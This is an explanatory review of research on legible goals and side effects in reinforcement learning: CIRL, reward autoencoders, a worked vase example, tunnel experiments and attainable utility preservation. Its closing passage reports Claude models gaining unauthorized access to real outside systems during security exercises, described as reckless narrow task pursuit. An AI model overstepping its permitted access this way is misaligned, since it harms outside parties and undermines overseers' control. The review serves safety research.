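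They therefore define a game for two players, a human and a robot. At the start, the game draws an initial state and a reward parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Both players know the prior distribution of θ, but only the human observes its value. At each step, both see the state, choose actions at the same time, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the two actions. Since the robot's reward depends on a parameter it doesn't know, the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, even if the rules don't directly reward either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

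### Paperclips and staples

A small example shows why the best teacher doesn't simply demonstrate expert behavior. A human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

An expert who thinks only about the current turn makes two of whichever item is worth more, and one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. The expert makes two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 1/2, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, she earns 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, and the total is 51, about 4 more than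 before.

For any θ, making two staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each gives 51. The two are equal at θ = 41/92 (about 0.446). The same calculation for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92 (about 0.554). Between these values, the best teacher makes one of each. Like the robot that moves its hand sideways, she accepts a slightly worse result now to be better understood.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw this comparison themselves. They describe their method for computing good demonstrations as analogous to legible motion, since both choose actions that help an observer infer the right answer. Anca Dragan worked on both. For larger problems, the simulated teacher picks the demonstration τ that maximizes

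φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) records how much the demonstration visits each feature of the environment, so φ(τ)·θ is the demonstration's reward. The second term penalizes any difference from φ_θ, the visits the robot would expect on average from someone with preferences θ. The parameter η sets the weight on teaching. The reward autoencoder's objective has the same overall form.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a grid where the robot had to learn the value of 3 or 10 features. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the time, and the robot then acted alone from a random position. Across 500 randomly chosen reward settings, robots that learned from instructive demonstrations lost less reward and estimated the reward function more accurately than those that learned from expert demonstrations. In their illustrated example, the instructive demonstrator visited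 both valuable areas, while the expert went straight to the most valuable one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid.

Teaching worked best when the robot assumed that the human was moderately rational. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behavior, the human can't show which of the many reward functions with the same best path she means. If it expects some deviation from the best path, she can use deviations to convey more.

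### Who informs whom

| Approach | Who knows the goal | Who infers it | What the inference changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward autoencoder | The agent | An outside observer | The agent's training score |
| Legible motion | The robot | A person nearby | What the person does next |
| CIRL | The human | The robot | What the robot does next |

The difference matters most when the designer has made a mistake. If the reward autoencoder works perfectly for the box-moving robot, the observer recovers the reward function that the designer wrote, in which the vase is worth nothing. The observer may then notice the omission and step in, which is an advantage over an unreadable robot. But the training objective gives the robot no reason to change its goal.

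A CIRL robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and never treats one as final. If some of them assign value to vases, a human who carefully steers around a vase provides evidence for those. The robot can improve its estimate for as long as the human keeps acting, and its own reward depends on getting the estimate right.

CIRL assumes that the human knows what she wants and that this doesn't change during the game. Her true reward function also has to be among those the robot considers possible. A robot that gives no probability to vases mattering will not learn that they do, however carefully she demonstrates. The robot must also interpret her actions correctly. In the paperclip example, a robot that expects pure expert behavior would take one of each to mean that θ is exactly 1/2. That error is harmless there, but in a larger problem a teacher and a learner with different conventions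 could misunderstand each other badly. The optimal solution avoids this by letting the two players agree on their policies before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players this way "clearly infeasible in reality", and leave open how a real person and a robot would arrive at matching policies.

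## Does a readable goal mean fewer side effects?

An agent trained as a reward autoencoder keeps whatever goal the designer gives it, so any protection for the vase has to come from the decoding itself. The conjecture that decoding will protect it rests on three premises:

1. A side effect makes the agent's behavior fit more than one goal.
2. The observer then becomes less confident about the true goal.
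3. The agent restores that confidence by avoiding the side effect, and not by some other means.

### The vase in numbers

This example uses made-up probabilities. An agent holding a box has one of three goals: put the box on the left shelf (A), put it on the right shelf (B), or break a vase (V). The vase stands on the direct route to the left shelf. An agent with goal A (an A-agent) smashes through the vase in 60% of episodes and takes a detour in the other 40%. A V-agent never takes the detour. It always smashes the vase, and half the time it then goes on to the left shelf.

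Suppose the observer knows these habits, considers the three goals equally likely, and watches a complete trip to the left shelf. If the agent smashed the vase, the probability of goal A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or 0.545. If it took the detour, the probability is 1, because only an A-agent reaches the left shelf that way. The decoding term is the logarithm of this probability, so smashing the vase incurs a penalty of 0.61 nats times the weight β, and the conjecture holds in this case. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

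But few people would expect a robot's goal to be breaking a vase. If V has a prior probability of 0.01, and A and B share the rest equally, the observer still gives goal A a probability of 0.983 after seeing the vase break. The penalty falls to 0.017 nats. If V isn't in the goal set, there is no penalty.

The result can even reverse. Suppose the only goals are A and B, equally likely, and the observer sees only the first move. A B-agent always starts along the detour, so smashing the vase raises the observer's probability for A to 1, while starting along the detour lowers it to 0.4 / (0.4 + 1), or 0.286. The decoding reward now favors smashing the vase by 1.25 nats.

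| Goals and view | Probability of A after smashing | Probability of A after the detour | Effect of decoding reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and V equally likely, whole trip | 0.545 | 1 | Smashing costs 0.61 nats |
| V has prior 0.01, whole trip | 0.983 | 1 | Smashing costs 0.017 nats |
| Only A and B, whole trip | 1 | 1 | None |
| Only A and B, first move | 1 | 0.286 | Detour costs 1.25 nats |

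The penalty also has to outweigh what the agent gains by doing damage. In the box-pushing test by Leike and colleagues, the agent lost two points by taking the careful route, scoring 43 instead of 45. If the agent also loses two points by going around the vase, β has to be above 3.3 when the three goals are equally likely. When V has a prior of 0.01, β has to be about 120. At that weight, the agent would lose 83 points for halving the observer's confidence, more than it could earn from the task.

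### Damage that no goal explains

The first premise therefore holds only if the goal set includes a goal that would produce the damage. Legibility experiments rarely include one. Lepers and colleagues used places to reach in a maze as the candidate goals, and Faria and colleagues used food to collect or prey to chase. With goal sets like these, breaking something on the way would not make another goal seem more likely to the observer.

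A designer could add a goal for every kind of damage, such as breaking the vase, gouging the wall or shorting out the socket. But the designer would then have to list the possible accidents, and the proposal was meant to make that list unnecessary.

A more general remedy is to let the observer conclude that none of the listed goals is right. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues add an "unknown" hypothesis to the observer's list in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2021). This hypothesis gives every possible behavior the same small probability, as if the agent were acting at random, and has a lower prior than the others. In their example, a manager thinks an office robot is delivering either coffee or mail. If those were the only hypotheses, a strange route that rules out mail would be strong evidence for coffee. The unknown hypothesis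 lets the manager conclude instead that the robot is doing something else.

Whether this protects the vase depends on what the observer expects. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the unknown hypothesis has a prior of 0.1 and assigns a probability of 0.01 to each of 100 possible behaviors. Goals A and B have priors of 0.45 each. If the observer expects A-agents to smash the vase 60% of the time, the probability of goal A after the trip is above 0.99 whether or not the vase breaks. If the observer expects A-agents to smash it only once in a thousand trips, the probability of goal A falls to 0.31 when the vase breaks.

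An observer who expects the agent to be careful, as a person might well do, can penalize damage that no listed goal would explain. But a decoder trained alongside the agent will learn to treat whatever the agent usually does as normal, even if that includes smashing the vase.

Many observer models instead expect the agent to be efficient, which can count against a careful agent. The modeled observer that Persiani and Hellström used with standard planners scores each candidate goal by dividing the cost of the lowest-cost plan for that goal by the cost of the lowest-cost plan consistent with the actions so far. If the route through the vase takes four steps and the detour takes six, smashing the vase scores 1 for goal A and the detour scores 0.67. Taking the detour therefore makes the agent look less likely to be heading for the left shelf, unless the cost function includes the vase.

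In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) call a plan explicable if it is close to what an observer who knows the goal expects. Dragan and colleagues use the word "predictable" in much the same way. If someone who knows that a robot is moving a box sees it drive through a vase, they may have no doubt about its goal but still find its behavior strange. Rewarding explicability would address that reaction more directly than rewarding legibility.

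Rewarding an agent for a readable goal would not always prevent damage. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate explicability with a robot whose protruding arm might hit a wall on the straight route to its goal. A longer route is better for the robot, but it looks wrong to an observer who expects the shortest path. A reward for meeting that expectation would encourage the robot to take the straight route and risk hitting the wall.

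### Other ways to make the goal clear

Even when a side effect confuses the observer, the agent may have easier ways to clear up the confusion. In the first version of the vase example, the observer also has trouble identifying the V-agent's goal, giving it a probability of only 0.455 when the agent smashes the vase and goes on to the left shelf. The V-agent can fix this without losing anything by stopping once it has broken the vase. Then only A-agents smash the vase and continue to the left shelf, so the observer identifies goal A with certainty. The A-agent no longer has any reason to take the detour.

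Training could also go the other way. If the A-agent cuts its smashing from 60% to 10% before the V-agent changes, smashing becomes stronger evidence for V, and the penalty rises from 0.61 to 1.79 nats. But the detour takes the A-agent extra time, while the V-agent loses nothing by stopping after the breakage. A fixed model of the observer would prevent this way of avoiding the penalty, because the observer's beliefs about V-agents would not change with their behavior.

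The agent can also signal its goal through a private code or an exaggerated movement and still cause the side effect. A robot that swings wide to show which shelf it is heading for might hit the vase. Signaling often takes extra actions too, as when the agent that Lepers and colleagues tested kept returning to a visible cell, and each extra movement could knock something over.

An agent that can talk can make its goal readable even more simply, by saying what it plans to do. *The Mirror Agent Model* describes a user study in which a robot told people some of its planned actions, choosing the most informative ones. People guessed its goal much faster than when it described the plan in order from the beginning or the end. A robot could announce that it was taking the box to the left shelf, drive straight through the vase, and still get a high decoding reward if the observer's estimate took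 the announcement into account.

### The nearest experiment

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that trained an agent with a reward for goal decoding and measured its side effects. Researchers working on side effects have also paid the idea little attention. In a 2017 review of approaches, Leike and colleagues discussed impact penalties, influence penalties and reward uncertainty from the 2016 paper, but not the reward autoencoder.

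The closest evidence comes from *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (Persiani and Hellström, 2021). They trained an agent to travel through simulated tunnels, 200 cells long and 12 wide, that contained colored patches and obstacles. The agent earned one point for each cell of its own color, and cells of other colors had no effect on its reward. If it hit an obstacle, it lost ten points and the episode ended. They then combined four of these tunnels into one with four colors, giving four possible policies that each sought a different color but avoided the same obstacles.

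They left the trained policy as it was and changed how the agent chose its actions. Their rule adds a legibility term to the value of each action:

Q_leg(π, s, a) = Q(π, s, a) + α log P(π | a, s)

Here Q(π, s, a) is the return the agent expects from taking action a in state s and then following its policy π. P(π | a, s) is the probability an observer assigns to the true policy after seeing that action, starting with all four policies equally likely. The weight α corresponds to β in the reward autoencoder. The main difference is that the observer judges each action without remembering the earlier ones.

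Persiani and Hellström tested the agent over 200 episodes at each weight. In the table, the two color columns show the agent's score as a share of the maximum possible for those colors. The last column shows the average probability the observer assigned to the true policy.

| Weight α | Own color | Other colors | Tunnels finished without hitting an obstacle | Probability of true policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
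| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 96% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.51 |

The agent learned nothing about the other colors from its own reward, but it stepped on them much less often when it was also rewarded for legibility. Even a legibility weight of 0.5 cut these steps by about half and lowered the agent's own score only slightly. Nobody explicitly programmed this avoidance, which is the kind of implicit regularization that Amodei and colleagues hoped for.

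But the agent avoided those cells because other policies sought them. If the cells were flower beds, the agent would avoid them only if walking on flower beds were another goal in its set. This case corresponds to the version of the vase example in which V is as likely as the other goals.

All four policies avoid obstacles, so hitting one doesn't help the observer tell which policy the agent is following. The agent avoided obstacles because of the ten-point penalty, the kind of hand-written rule that a general remedy for side effects should make unnecessary. As the weight on legibility rose, it began to override this penalty, and the share of tunnels the agent failed to finish grew from 1% to 13%.

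A separate test used an empty 7×7 grid with three possible goals in the corners. The original policies moved along whichever wall was convenient, while the legible ones chose a wall that pointed to a single goal, or walked through the middle of the grid to stay away from the other goals. These routes depended on where the other goals were, so the legibility term would not have steered the agent around a vase in the middle of the grid.

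Neither test involved people. The observer used the agent's own values to interpret its actions, so it had a far better model of the agent than a stranger would. *The Mirror Agent Model*, a follow-up posted in September 2026, repeats the same tunnel results. It adds an early demonstration in which the agent explains its policy by highlighting its own color and the obstacles in the tunnel, but not the other colors. It includes no new measurement of side effects.

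### Protecting options directly

Most work on side effects has instead tried to keep the agent from destroying options. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues did this with attainable utility preservation (AUP), which uses the reward

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the return the agent could expect on the i-th of n auxiliary goals after taking the action, and λ is the weight of the penalty. In the SafeLife experiments, a single auxiliary goal was often enough. That goal came from an ordinary autoencoder, which compressed the agent's view of the grid into one number.

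Compared with a standard agent, AUP earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects on a task with cells that appeared at random. But on a task that involved removing cells, it cut side effects by only a quarter, and on another it earned less reward than the standard agent. When the researchers made the penalty too large, the agent stopped moving.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a related method that rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out an unknown second task in the same environment, such as putting flowers in a vase. In a small grid world, an ordinary agent broke the vase in every episode. An agent trained with an exact calculation of the future-task reward never broke it, while one trained with a neural network's estimate of that reward broke it 0.12 times per episode.

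The future-task method protects the vase if some possible goal requires it to be intact, whereas a reward autoencoder protects it if some possible goal would involve breaking it. The first condition is much easier to meet, because people might want to do many things with an intact vase.

Trying to preserve options can make an agent interfere with other people. In another grid world, a conveyor belt carried a plate of sushi to a customer, and the agent learned to take the plate off the belt because some future tasks would be impossible once the customer ate the sushi. To prevent this, the method compares the agent's effects with a baseline, such as doing nothing, and ignores options that would have disappeared anyway. With this baseline and an exact calculation, the agent left the sushi alone.

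Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, proved that an agent whose designer will reveal the true reward function later should balance its expected reward now against its ability to pursue a range of goals afterward. This gave the general approach a firmer basis, but they wrote that the choice of baseline "remains more of an art than a science". They tested AUP against an ordinary agent on 1,000 random reward functions in each of two grid worlds. AUP did better on 78% of the functions in the box-pushing world, but on only 49% in a world where the agent had to avoid bumping into a person.

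These results date from 2020 to 2022 and all come from grid worlds, so they don't show how well the methods would work for a robot in a real room. Direct penalties do at least have measured successes, including more recent ones in the 2025 plant experiments by Colaço Carr and colleagues.

### What readable goals can still offer

The reward autoencoder needs neither a measure of change nor a baseline. It gives the agent no general reason to preserve options, so the agent has no incentive to keep the sushi from the customer. If "take the sushi" is in the goal set, an agent with a different goal will be harder to decode if it goes out of its way to grab the plate.

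The same reasoning applies to other behavior that looks like the pursuit of a different goal. If a robot is supposed to move a box but also collects every key in the building, an observer who considers "collect keys" a realistic goal will doubt that moving the box is its only goal. Tunnel agents avoided other colors for the same reason, which gives this narrower claim some experimental support.

Readable behavior could also let people step in when an agent has the wrong goal. Sreedharan and colleagues say that an obvious use of legibility is to establish whether the agent's goal is what the person wants. This benefit doesn't depend on the conjecture about side effects, but someone has to be watching and able to intervene.

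A readable goal is less useful when the goal is right but the agent pursues it harmfully. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises or tried to evade oversight. It attributed their behavior partly to recklessness, which it defines as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

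These incidents show that an agent can stick to its assigned task and still cause serious harm, but they don't test the reward autoencoder, because nobody had trained the models to make their goals readable. An observer who considered "attack this company" a possible goal might have been less sure what the models were trying to do. But the assigned task was to break into a computer system, so the observer would have had much the same doubt if the target had been simulated, as intended.
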